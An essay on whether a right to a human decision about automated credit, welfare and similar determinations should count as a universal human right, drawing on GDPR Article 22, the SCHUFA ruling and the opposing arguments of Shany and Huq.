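# The right to a human decision as a universal human right

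## What a right to a human decision is and what would make it a human right

A right to a human decision is a claim that a human being, not a computer system alone, should make certain decisions about a person or be able to reconsider them. Typical examples are decisions to refuse a loan, end a welfare benefit or reject a job application. France was the first country to put such a right into law, in 1978, and versions now exist in European Union law, Chinese law and two international treaties. Legislatures or groups of states created these legal rights, which protect the people those laws cover. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether everyone has such a right simply as a human being, as everyone has a right to a fair trial.

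A German case shows how these decisions come about. In or before 2018, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that supplies German businesses with credit scores. A SCHUFA score predicts how likely someone is to do something, such as repay a loan. To calculate it, SCHUFA places the person in a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, lost,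 and went to court. In December 2023, her case led to the main European ruling on the subject, *Case C‑634/21* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

If OQ had a right to a human decision, what she could do with it would depend on its form. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, the international lawyer Yuval Shany found three forms in existing law. Under a ban, the lender may not refuse her based on a score alone, and she does not have to object or even know that software was involved. Under an opt-out, the lender may leave the decision to software unless she asks for a person to make it. Under a right of appeal, the software decides, but she can take a refusal to a person with the power to change it.

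These forms differ in what they require the decision subject, the person the decision is about, to do. A ban protects even a woman who never finds out why the bank turned her down, while opt-outs and appeals protect only people who know about them and have the time and confidence to use them. The forms also differ in when a human becomes involved, and the American legal scholar Aziz Huq suggests in *A Right to a Human Decision* that claims to such a right are really about that timing.

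### The legal texts, 1978 to 2023

The French parliament chose a ban. Article 2 of its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), covered decisions that involve appraising someone's conduct, and it treated courts more strictly than everyone else. A court could not base such a decision on an automated profile of the person at all. A public authority or a private body could use a profile, but not as its only basis. So a ministry or a bank could consult the computer so long as something else also counted, while a judge could not rely on the computer's profile even alongside other evidence. Article 3 added a right to know and to contest the data and the reasoning behind an automated result that someone uses against you. (SCHUFA's answer to OQ, forty years later and in another country, would have fallen well short of that.)

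Few countries followed France until 1995, when the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive. A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, and Article 15 of this one required them to grant a right against certain automated decisions. *Minding the machine*, by the legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000), identifies four conditions that all had to hold for the right to apply. There had to be a decision, it had to have legal effects for the person or affect her significantly, it had to be based solely on automated processing, and that processing had to be intended to evaluate something personal about her, such as her creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

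The last condition excluded many routine decisions. Bygrave thought Article 15 clearly did not apply if a cash machine refused you money because your account was empty, since nobody had evaluated your character. It did apply if the bank's software refused you because of a pattern in your past payments. A decision on a retirement pension, calculated from income and assets, was harder to classify, though Bygrave saw solid grounds for including it.

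The directive left the form of the right to each country. Belgium enacted a prohibition, while Norway, which is outside the EU but followed the directive, gave people a right to object. An objection might achieve little, because on Bygrave's reading an organisation that received one had to review its criteria critically but did not have to change them. Software could still decide alone where a statute with safeguards authorised it. It could also do so when making a contract, provided that the person got what she had asked for or had some safeguard, such as a chance to put her point of view. A lender could therefore approve a loan automatically but had to take more care over a refusal. The European Commission, which drafted the directive, suggested in 1992 that if an applicant's score was negative, the lender might hold back its final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study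 of the case.

The Commission gave two reasons for the article. First, people would no longer be able to influence decisions about themselves if institutions judged them only by their "data shadow", the trace they leave in databases. Second, a computer's result looks objective, so officials may give it too much weight and abdicate their responsibility. A right to a human decision does not fully address this second concern, because an official who defers to the computer is still formally the decision-maker.

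Huq found few signs that the French law or the national laws under the directive had changed much in practice. Bygrave compared Article 15 of the directive to a house of cards because the right did not apply if any one of its conditions was unmet. The one German ruling Huq mentions held that the article did not cover credit scoring.

The EU replaced the directive with the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied directly in every member state since May 2018 and carries heavy fines. Article 22 gives a person a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The directive's condition about evaluating personal aspects now appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble.

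Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, the article leaves the safeguards to that statute, but the CJEU has since read recital 71 as requiring at least the same protections. Organisations may use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion, in these excepted decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with further safeguards.

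Outside the EU the wording is often looser. The Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation of European states, opened a revised data protection treaty, *Convention 108+* (2018), for signature. Article 9 gives every individual a right not to face a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". Software may therefore decide, as long as the person gets some kind of hearing. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe wrote that she should have the chance to show that the data are inaccurate or that the profile does not fit her situation. It gave as examples the refusal of a social benefit and the rating of someone's credit by software alone. The article does not mention a human, though its drafters presumably imagined one considering the person's views. The right also does not apply where a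 law with suitable safeguards authorises the decision. According to Shany, 31 states, three of them outside Europe, had ratified the treaty by December 2023, and it needed 38 to enter into force.

Shany counts two more texts from outside Europe. The African Union's Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection (the Malabo Convention), adopted in 2014, contains a version of the right and came into force in June 2023 with 15 states parties. In China, Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows people to demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their rights and interests, and to reject it if software alone made it. This is closest to an opt-out, except that the person can use it after the decision has been made. The White House's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) also described an opt-out in favour of a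 human alternative.

Shany sees this spread as a sign of growing international acceptance of the right, but concedes that its contents are still changing. The rules differ greatly. A French judge in 1978 could not use an automated profile even as one factor among many, whereas a state that follows Convention 108+ can let software decide a benefit claim as long as the state has taken the claimant's views into account. Both rules can fairly go by the same name, but an argument that supports the weaker one may not support the stricter one.

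### When a decision is "solely" automated

From the directive onwards, most of these texts depend on the word "solely". On a very strict reading, no decision is ever solely automated, because people write the programs. Bygrave pointed out that this would leave the right with no practical effect, and proposed asking instead whether any person had exercised real influence on the outcome. A loan officer who glances at each score, signs the form and never departs from the recommendation has formally made the decision, but on Bygrave's test it is still solely automated, because nobody actively assessed the result before it became official.

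The European data protection authorities took a similar position in their guidance on the GDPR. Huq reports that, under this guidance, a "meaningful" review by a person takes a decision outside Article 22, and the reviewer must consider other factors before making the final decision. Huq objects that the GDPR doesn't explain how to assess the quality of such a review. An outsider can see that a person signed the decision but will find it much harder to tell whether she thought about it.

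OQ's case raised a different difficulty, because one organisation, SCHUFA, produced the score and another, the lender, refused the loan. The administrative court in Wiesbaden reasoned that if only the refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not get an explanation from either. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it would not have made the decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be the decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

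The CJEU held that establishing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender "draws strongly" on that score. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the term broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. On the score's effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. Any other reading would have made Article 22 easy to get around.

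The CJEU also settled what form the right takes in EU law by calling Article 22 a "prohibition in principle", which an organisation can breach even if the person affected never invokes it. The exceptions to the prohibition come with something like an appeal. Huq had read Article 22 as an opt-out, and Shany, writing four days after the judgment, still described it as one.

Under the ruling, a company may still produce credit scores if it meets one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German statute SCHUFA might rely on, because it regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The ruling also rests heavily on the finding about banks' behaviour. The case would be different for a lender that treated the score as one factor among several and often lent to people with poor scores. The judges set no figure for how closely a lender must follow a score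 before the score counts as the decision.

### What separates a human right from a legal right

OQ's protection under Article 22 comes from EU legislation, and a legislature can change its own laws. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with new provisions, as EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* records. A human right is supposed to be harder to take away. Shany identifies three features that distinguish human rights from other rights in international law: universality, inalienability and obligations on states.

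Universality means that everyone holds the right as a human being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights*, it also means that people have the right whether or not their own country's law or customs recognise it. The number of statutes that grant a right to a human decision therefore cannot prove or disprove that it is a human right. Universality has limits, since only adult citizens or residents can vote and some treaties protect particular groups, such as children or migrant workers. A human right also does not have to be ancient. The rights to a fair trial, social security and education all presuppose modern institutions, so nobody can dismiss a right against automated decisions merely because it would have meant nothing in 1700.

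Inalienability means that a person cannot lose the right, either through bad conduct or by giving it away. The encyclopedia doubts that every human right passes this test, since anyone who accepts prison as a punishment accepts that criminals can forfeit their freedom of movement. It suggests that human rights may only need to be "very hard to lose". An inalienable right need not be absolute. States may restrict most human rights if the restriction meets a limitation test. Under the test in Convention 108+, which is typical, the law must provide for the restriction, and the restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society for a listed aim, such as public safety or the rights of others.

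Human rights primarily impose duties on states. SCHUFA is a private company, as lenders usually are, so in OQ's case a human right to a human decision would oblige Germany to pass and enforce laws that protect her from what companies do, whereas it would bind a ministry directly. Placing the duty on the companies themselves is harder. *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (Shany, 2025) describes this as a major challenge for a body of law that states built mainly to regulate states.

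Unlike Shany, the encyclopedia lists high priority as a feature of human rights. A human right has to matter enough to compete with things like national security and prosperity. A right can gain legal recognition without meeting this standard. Suppose that most countries ratified a treaty giving everyone free entry to national parks. Free entry would then be a human right in international law, but most people would still doubt that it was important enough to deserve the name. Philosophers who fear "human rights inflation", the loss of value that comes from declaring too many rights, have proposed tests for new candidates. The right should protect something very important against a common and serious threat. The burdens it places on others should be justifiable and no larger than necessary, and most countries should be able to deliver it. A treaty could make the right to a human decision a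 human right in international law without showing that it passes these tests.

### Three ways to ground the right

Someone who thinks that the right to a human decision passes such tests can argue for it in three ways, which need different premises.

The simplest argument treats a right to a human decision as an application of a right that everyone already has, the right to a fair hearing. If a hearing is fair only when a person conducts it, then everyone already has a right to a human decision wherever the right to a fair hearing applies, and courts need only recognize it. The argument fails if a system with no human in it could provide everything that a fair hearing requires. It also covers only the decisions that the right to a fair hearing covers. The due process rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, mainly concern trials and punishment,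 which are very different from a bank's refusal of a loan. A related argument borrows from the philosopher Henry Shue, who defended a right to subsistence because people cannot fully enjoy any other right without it. A defender of human decisions could try to show that they are indispensable in the same way, for instance to equality, even though no equality right mentions them.

An argument by analogy starts from the reasons behind an existing right. One reason for fair hearings is that a powerful body should not decide matters important to someone without listening to her. If a bank's software does this, the same reason supports a similar protection, even where the right to a hearing does not apply. Shany argues in roughly this way. Shany finds the right to a human decision hard to fit inside privacy, free expression or due process, and concludes that it would have to be a new human right.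 But Shany thinks it would fit well alongside due process, political participation, equality and dignity, because the reasons lawmakers give for it resemble the reasons behind those rights. A critic can accept the resemblance but deny that it is close enough, for example because a borrower can often try another bank while a defendant cannot try another court.

The right could also rest on an interest of its own that automated decisions threaten and no existing right protects, such as an interest in having another person answer for how one is treated. There are precedents for recognising new rights when new threats appear. The UN General Assembly, for example, recognised a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment in 2022, as the climate crisis worsened. Existing theories could supply the interest. James Griffin, for example, grounds human rights in people's ability to form and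 pursue their own idea of a worthwhile life. But Shany reports that many people who work in human rights are averse to new rights because they fear rights inflation, and this kind of argument gives them the most to object to. Its defender has to show that the interest is weighty for people everywhere, and that a decision can harm it even when everything else about the decision is in order. OQ, for instance, would need to have a complaint even if SCHUFA had opened its files to her and every entry had been correct.

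## The case that it belongs among the universal human rights

Yuval Shany thinks that the lack of a human decision-maker could itself justify a new human right. He sat on the UN Human Rights Committee from 2013 to 2020 and chaired it for part of that time, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ethics in AI Lunchtime Seminars*. The committee's experts monitor how states apply the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 treaty that protects rights such as fair trial and free expression.

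### How new human rights win recognition

Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, studied how campaigners and lawmakers have argued for new human rights. They usually made moral claims for a right, analysed the problem it would solve and pointed to broad political support. The moral claims have to explain why everyone should hold the right, why nobody should lose it and why others should bear duties because of it. The analysis has to show that recognising the right would do more good than harm.

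The campaign for a right to a healthy environment fits this pattern. Its supporters argued that pollution and climate change threaten people's lives and health, pointed to a worsening crisis, and won the backing of the UN General Assembly.

Shany then looked for the same three elements in the preparatory papers, preambles and explanatory reports of laws that grant a right to a human decision. In December 2023 he concluded that the right was "well on its way" to becoming a universal human right.

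### The moral claims and the rights they resemble

Lawmakers have complained that automated decisions are arbitrary. If a lender's software turns someone down and nobody can tell her why, the refusal will look arbitrary to her even if it had a sound statistical basis. Human rights law already limits arbitrary power in some areas. The ICCPR forbids arbitrary detention and arbitrary interference with privacy, and courts must give reasons for their judgments. Shany's white paper from 2025, *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, traces the problem to "black box" systems, whose results even their developers often cannot predict or explain. OQ's problem was somewhat different, because SCHUFA knew which factors it had used and chose not to tell her. A human credit officer could also have withheld them.

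A related complaint is that nobody is accountable for an automated decision. One company may design a system, another may sell it and a ministry may use it, so when something goes wrong each can blame the others. The ICCPR entitles people to an effective remedy when a state violates their rights, but a remedy requires someone who can be held responsible.

Lawmakers also object that automated decisions lack democratic legitimacy and shut out the people they affect. Shany links this objection to the right to political participation. The resemblance is looser here, because a claimant who wants a say in her own benefit case is asking for something more like a hearing than a vote on how everyone is governed.

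The comparison with equality is closer. Software that learns from past decisions can repeat the prejudices in them. It can also disadvantage a group without using a forbidden category, because something innocuous, such as a postcode, stands in for one. Shany also objects that systems that work by correlation, even unprejudiced ones, treat a person as a member of a group, whether or not she wants to belong to it. SCHUFA did this to OQ when it assumed she would behave like people with similar characteristics.

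The dignity objection develops the European Commission's earlier concern about "data shadows". Shany argues that software has no empathy for people and treats them as sets of data, although they are moral agents with feelings and aspirations.

In 2023 Shany listed the complaints alongside four recognised values (due process, political participation, equality and dignity) without pairing them off. With the detail from his white paper, they match up roughly like this:

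| Complaint about automated decisions | Recognised right it resembles | What that right leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| They are arbitrary | Due process and the bans on arbitrary treatment | Many decisions by private companies, which have no general duty under human rights law to give reasons |
| Nobody answers for them | Effective remedy | Harms that no one can trace to a responsible person or company |
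| They lack democratic legitimacy | Political participation | Power that private companies exercise through software |
| They exclude the person affected | Due process and political participation | A say in decisions outside legal proceedings and public affairs |
| They discriminate | Equality | Disadvantages that do not follow the lines of a traditionally protected group |
| They reduce a person to data | Dignity and the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment | Decisions by machine that are not otherwise humiliating |

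### The problem and the political support

The other two parts of the pattern have less support. On the problem, the lawmakers Shany cites say that AI is developing fast, is spreading into more areas of life and has uncertain effects. They worry most about facial recognition by the police and software that advises judges. These are reasons for concern, but a proper weighing of harms and benefits must also count what people gain from automation and what goes wrong when humans decide.

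A better analysis could start from scale. In a January 2026 lecture, summarised in NUS Faculty of Law's *SLATE IX* (2026), Shany stressed that AI lets institutions use profiling and similar practices far more widely than before. A prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants he sees, who can go to another bank, but a flawed score affects an applicant at every bank that buys it. This weakens the objection that a borrower, unlike a defendant in court, can always try somewhere else.

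As for political support, Shany conceded in 2023 that lawmakers tended not to claim it, though he expected this to change. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of the idea, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed some version of the right. But endorsing it in ethics guidelines commits a government to little, and the United States has since abandoned its Blueprint.

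### The inhumanity of the decision-maker

Shany thinks existing rights offer some protection against bad automated decisions. If software discriminates, the right to equality applies, and in legal proceedings due process may already require a human. But he argues that existing rights don't address the "inhumanity" of AI systems, by which he means that they cannot feel emotions, relate authentically to a person or regard her as more than a collection of data points. A system could be accurate, unbiased and transparent and still be inhuman in this sense.

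His white paper proposes seven rights for an international AI bill of human rights, including separate rights on bias, transparency and accountability. If states adopted and enforced those, they would address most of the complaints in the table. The case for a right to a human decision would then rest mainly on the objections that software excludes people from decisions about their own lives and does not see them as people.

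In *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* (2024), Shany argues that being judged by a machine matters for a person's status even when the result is fair. Whoever has the power to decide another person's fate stands above that person in a hierarchy, so giving this power to a machine suggests, at least to some of the people affected, that machines rank above human beings. A chance to put the case to a human would therefore reaffirm the person's standing as well as correct mistakes. A critic could reply that when a bank uses software to make decisions, the bank holds the power and the software is only its instrument, so nobody ranks below a machine.

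Lawyers have not so far read the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment as a right to treatment by humans, although it seems the obvious existing right to cover this concern. The ban developed alongside the prohibition of torture. It would not help someone who received an ordinary, polite refusal from an automated process, though it might help someone whom the process had humiliated.

Privacy is another candidate. Priit Pikamäe, the Advocate General who advised the CJEU on OQ's case, linked her protection under the GDPR to the rights to private life and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The judges did not mention the Charter. Shany (2025), in *How far can you go?*, suggests that they may have doubted whether those rights extended that far. He has doubts too, because replacing a human decision-maker with an algorithm does not in itself make a decision more intrusive,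 and a clerk working out OQ's score by hand would have needed to know just as much about her.

Courts adapt old treaties to new technology. The ICCPR protects expression through "any other media", so it covers the internet, which its drafters could not have had in mind. Shany thinks that judges should stay close to the treaty's words, its drafters' intentions and the legitimate expectations of the states that joined it when they adapt it. He finds little support for a general right to a human decision in any of these. The treaties have no similarly open wording about who or what makes a decision, their drafters are unlikely to have foreseen a need to regulate people's dealings with AI, and it is unclear whether states would accept such an expansion. Reading the right into privacy would also expand what Shany calls a "mega-human right", which already extends to reputation, air pollution and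 forced evictions and is hard to apply because it is so broad. He would prefer elected bodies to create the new right openly.

So Shany argues by analogy from the values behind several existing rights rather than deriving the new right from one of them. An analogy proves less than a derivation, because a value can count in favour of something without making it a right. Dignity is a reason for tax officials to be polite, for example, but few people think a rude official violates human rights. The complaint behind the new right also has to resemble those that equality law already handles closely enough for equality's standing as a human right to support it, but not so closely that a new right is unnecessary.

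### What the right would cover

In the white paper, Shany proposes that the AI bill of human rights start as a non-binding document. He developed the plan through consultations with experts at research centres in Oxford, Geneva, Harvard and Pretoria. Most of them accepted that human rights law needed some new norms for AI, but they disagreed about whether it needed a new bill of rights. Some preferred to let judges and scholars build on existing law gradually.

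The right to a human decision would apply to decisions with significant implications, including those about someone's legal rights. Shany's examples are immigration status, welfare benefits, job applications, promotions, credit and medical treatment. The right would not apply to trivial matters, such as what appears in a social media feed or who qualifies for a special offer.

Under Shany's wording, a recommendation would count as a decision if people rely on it as one in practice or are likely to follow it routinely. Shany takes this from the SCHUFA ruling but appears to go slightly further. The CJEU had a finding about how banks actually behaved, but Shany's test would let someone object to a scoring system before it had any track record, if they could show that staff would probably follow its recommendations.

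Under this right, people and software could share the decision-making, or a person could oversee the software. Software could also decide alone if the person subject to the decision had an accessible and effective appeal to a human. Whoever oversaw the system or heard the appeal would have to be able to carry out "meaningful review and reconsideration". Organisations would also have to tell people when AI was involved.

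Shany starts from the position that people should be able to opt out of AI decisions or challenge them before a human, subject to the usual test for limiting human rights. This is much milder than the French ban of 1978 but stricter than the GDPR in one respect, because he considers the exceptions in Article 22 too generous for a human right.

Shany does not define "meaningful", so the draft is open to the objection that Huq made to the GDPR. *The right to human decision* raises the broader difficulty that the line between a human decision and an AI decision is not always clear and will blur further as people and AI systems decide together. Suppose a welfare officer reads an AI system's summary of a claim, considers the refusal the system has drafted and agrees with it. She has the power to change the outcome, but everything she knows about the claimant came from the system. Shany's draft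 does not settle whether the claimant has had a human decision.

The right to a human decision could clash with another right Shany proposes, a right of access to AI systems. In his 2026 lecture he observed that AI-assisted diagnosis may outperform human doctors, which could oblige states to provide it. A patient might then have a right to AI-assisted diagnosis as well as a right to refuse it. In principle she can hold both rights, since each leaves the choice to her, but a hospital with a small budget would still have to find the money for both kinds of diagnosis.

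### Human-to-human interaction

Shany adds a second, broader right. People also deal with AI systems that teach them, nurse them or answer their questions, and he proposes that in important situations they should be able to deal with a human instead. In an interview for the University of Oxford's *AI and Human Rights* (2025), he gave the examples of a patient who wants a human doctor to diagnose her and a student who wants a human professor. The white paper applies the right to sensitive situations that can make people feel powerless, humiliated or anxious, and to situations that affect important needs. A defendant before a judge and a claimant before a welfare officer are both in such situations. AI could still take part as long as a human did too, and a company could probably leave routine consumer complaints to a machine.

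Shany joins the two rights partly because decisions and interactions are hard to separate. An AI tutor that gives a pupil easier exercises has made a judgment about her, although she might not call it a decision. Shany points to such "internal decisions", including how much support a system offers different pupils or patients. They can be as biased or as hard to explain as a decision to refuse a loan. But his main reason is again dignity. At their best, he writes, dealings between people involve empathy, solidarity, compassion, humour and friendship, and some people find it dehumanising to lose these.

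He also builds on a right that several laws and declarations recognise, the right to know when one is dealing with an AI system. He argues that this knowledge might be meaningless to people who can do nothing about it. That seems too strong, because a patient who learns that a chatbot wrote her advice can check it with a pharmacist or simply trust it less, even if she has no right to demand a doctor.

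The broader right is easier to doubt than the narrower one. Many people might prefer the machine, and not every preference deserves to become a right. In the Oxford interview, Shany accepted that people could disagree about whether there should be such a right at all. He also ties its importance to a "present transitional phase" in which people still think of dealing with humans as normal. If the harm depends on what people are used to, patients who grow up with robotic nurses may not suffer it, and a right that everyone holds as a human being should not lapse because habits have changed. A defender could answer that what people find degrading has always depended partly on custom. Human rights courts accept this when they find a violation in conduct they once allowed. The right to be spared degrading treatment remains even as its applications change.

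### Predicting recognition and justifying a right

Shany calls his criteria for new rights "mostly descriptive" and says that they do not propose a new approach to justifying such rights. The framework can help to "evaluate and predict" whether a candidate is ready for full legal recognition, so his 2023 verdict was largely a forecast.

A forecast of this kind can be right even if the reasons behind the new law are bad. Suppose lawmakers in fifty countries sincerely but wrongly believed that algorithms discriminate more than officials do. Their moral claims, their account of the problem and their numbers would still fit the pattern. By 2025 Shany had moved beyond description. He argues in the white paper that people urgently need new human rights protections against AI systems, and his reasons have to be judged separately from the forecast.

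A defender could treat wide agreement as evidence that those reasons are good, though it is weaker evidence than if legislatures with very different traditions had arrived at the right independently. Shany notes that EU legislation strongly influenced many of the later texts, and the copying is sometimes easy to see. The African Union's Malabo Convention, for example, covers only automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, the same condition that Bygrave identified in the European directive of 1995.

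Evidence about the outcomes of automated decisions would strengthen the case more. Shany himself writes that concerns about the quality of AI systems raise human rights issues "if proven true". A defender of the right would have to show that the harms are common and serious, and that a human decision-maker would reduce them.

The analogy can also support an argument from consistency. Most people accept that everyone has a right to a fair hearing. If the reason for that right applies just as strongly to automated decisions, anyone who accepts it but rejects a right to a human decision has to point to a relevant difference. The argument depends on what actually justifies fair hearings, which may not be the reason lawmakers give. The analogy would fail if hearings matter mainly because they produce accurate verdicts, since a more accurate machine would serve the same purpose. But if hearings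 matter because a person whose life is about to change deserves an answer from another person, then OQ also deserved an answer from a person.

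## The case that no general right to a human decision is justified

Huq doubts that people should have a right to a human decision simply because the decision will change their lives. In a 2020 article, he looked for a justification for a general right and concluded that there was none. He concentrated on decisions by the state, such as whether to release a defendant on bail or pay someone a benefit, because the stakes there make the case for the right about as strong as it gets. His study would have excluded the refusal of OQ's loan, since he thought companies used algorithms in too many different ways for a single analysis.

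He was also thinking specifically of machine learning, software that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to predict something about a new one, such as how likely a defendant is to commit a crime while on bail.

### The timing argument

Huq builds a larger argument on Bygrave's point that people write the programs. Engineers choose the type of model, and each type finds some kinds of pattern more readily than others. People select the data the model learns from, which often record what other people did, such as whom the police chose to arrest. Engineers then adjust the model until its results satisfy them. Once it is running, staff check its output and maintain the computers.

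Most of this human judgment comes before the system classifies a person. If the right required only that a human be involved at some point, every system would already satisfy it. So Huq concludes that the right has content only if it requires human judgment after the system has classified someone.

Lawyers make a similar distinction between rules and standards. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 50 miles per hour has decided most of the matter before anyone drives. If it tells people to "drive reasonably" instead, a court has to work out afterward what that means. Someone who demands a human decision also wants some of the deciding to happen afterward, when a person can look at her case.

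Supporters of the right therefore have to explain why this later judgment is worth having. It isn't enough that the engineers who built the system had never heard of the people it would be used on, because the legislators who set the speed limit had never heard of most drivers either, and few people think that this wrongs anyone. A driver can usually contest a speeding ticket in court, which helps the supporters' case somewhat, but the court can't decide that driving above the limit was reasonable. Huq thinks that without a better explanation, the demand for a human might be little more than an "aesthetic preference" about how people deal with the state.

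### Four families of grounds

Huq sorts the possible explanations for a right to a human decision into four groups, the most obvious of which is accuracy. If people made fewer mistakes than machines, everyone would have a reason to want a person to decide. But Huq reads the evidence as mostly favouring machines on predictions that either could make.

Other arguments for the right appeal to the interests of the person affected, who may want to take part in the decision or give reasons why it should go her way. Huq replies that American law seldom protects participation for its own sake, that facing an official can be more humiliating than facing a computer, and that letting officials override software tends to add errors.

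The right might also rest on the idea that a state should act for reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq answers that officials often act without stating reasons and that they generalise about people too. He adds that an algorithm does have reasons behind it, because its designers had purposes when they built it.

The remaining grounds concern society as a whole. A state that no longer needs a person to make each decision can use its power more cheaply, so it may use more of it. Huq gives the example of armed drones that could kill without a human in control. Software also needs a fully specified goal, whereas a human official can adapt a loosely worded law as circumstances change. Huq takes both points seriously. But these benefits of human decisions would go to everyone, and an individual right would make them depend on who invoked it. He thinks there are more direct ways to restrain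 the state if the public needs that.

For each value offered in support of the right, Huq replies that the law does not generally honour it, that humans serve it no better than machines do, or that system-wide oversight would serve it better than reviewing single cases. He wants the law to encourage better systems, and he fears that the right could do harm by correcting mistakes one appeal at a time while leaving the faulty software in place. Distrust of machines can also do harm. In 2018, after pressure from the community, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and went back to human choices, which found them far less often. A right to a human decision would not have applied to the program, because it classified pipes and not people, but abandoning it still hurt residents.

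### The person the system gets wrong

Huq takes the hardest case for his argument from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance. An automated background check using data from the web wrongly flagged her, and she lost the assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

Huq answers that an error is not by itself a wrong, legally or morally. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty, so the public already accepts that they will convict some innocent people. Taylor has a complaint only if the system that classified her was flawed, and the remedy is then a better system.

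Huq is concerned about the other applicants. A right of appeal would be open to everyone the system had refused, including people it had refused correctly, whom Huq calls the Elizabeth Taylors. Some of them will appeal and win, because a human reviewer cannot easily tell who is honest. The people most likely to appeal may also be better educated or better off. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 100 people. Reviewers correct 60 of these mistakes but also approve 80 people whom the software had rightly refused. There are now 120 mistakes instead of 100, and if money is short, the 80 approvals come at the expense of others in need. Catherine Taylor may well be among the 60, but the people who lose out because of the 80 will probably never know it, so their cases go unreported.

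On a common view, though, the whole purpose of rights is to protect individuals from sums like this one. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) develops the point for automated decisions. Accuracy describes how a rule performs on average. If a background check is right about 99 people in 100, we still don't know whether Taylor is the hundredth. The paper therefore argues that a decision-maker should not presume that the rule fits her. The decision-maker must first take care to rule out that she is an exception, and must take more care when a mistake would do more harm. This also involves considering how far the rule is tailored to the individual and how uncertain it is.

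The paper agrees with Huq that a rule can make mistakes without violating anyone's rights, but they differ on what else Taylor can demand. Huq would ask whether the system was sound. Under the right to be an exception, a sound system might not be enough if nobody had taken proper care over the chance that it was wrong about her. That care need not come from a human decision-maker. Software that measured its uncertainty and held back doubtful cases for further checks could provide much of it. The objection therefore weakens Huq's answer to Taylor but doesn't show that she had a right to a human decision.

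Huq's comparison with criminal trials also helps him less than it appears to. Courts that demand proof beyond reasonable doubt accept more mistakes overall, letting many guilty people go free in order to convict fewer innocent ones, because they regard a wrongful conviction as much worse. Article 14 of the ICCPR goes further and gives everyone convicted of a crime the right to have a higher court review the case, however reliable the trial courts are overall. Huq could reply that prison is worse than losing housing assistance, so individual review is worth the resources in one case and not in the other. That is reasonable, but it makes the right depend on the stakes, which were high for Taylor.

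### A right to a well-calibrated decision

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human decision. Statisticians call a model well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20 percent of the people given a 20 percent risk of doing something go on to do it. Huq uses the term more broadly. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common performance standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he admits that much work remains to specify what this requires. The reference to industry standards looks like a weak point, because a background check may meet them despite making a kind of mistake that every supplier makes.

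People usually enforce constitutional rights through individual lawsuits. In a companion article, *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, Huq argues that such lawsuits are poorly suited to machine learning, because the important choices concern the design of the whole system. He would combine regulation in advance with collective lawsuits.

Such lawsuits may be easier to bring against some systems than others. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) points out that when one algorithm replaces many human decision-makers, everyone it harms can cite the same fault, which helps them sue as a group. But if an AI system treats each person differently, a court may find that their claims have too little in common. A faulty background check that a housing authority runs on every applicant would be a good target for a group lawsuit, but a system that tailored its questions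 and criteria to each applicant would be harder to challenge this way.

Even where enforcement works, the new right would not always help someone in Taylor's position. She could join others in forcing the authority to fix a check that used bad data, but the right would not help her if the check was well calibrated and she was one of the few people it got wrong.

Cary Coglianese, an administrative law scholar, largely agrees with Huq but describes the alternative to a right to a human decision more broadly in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. He reads Huq as saying that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. He argues that if machines work better in the ways that matter, there is at least a presumptive case against a right to a worse decision by a human.

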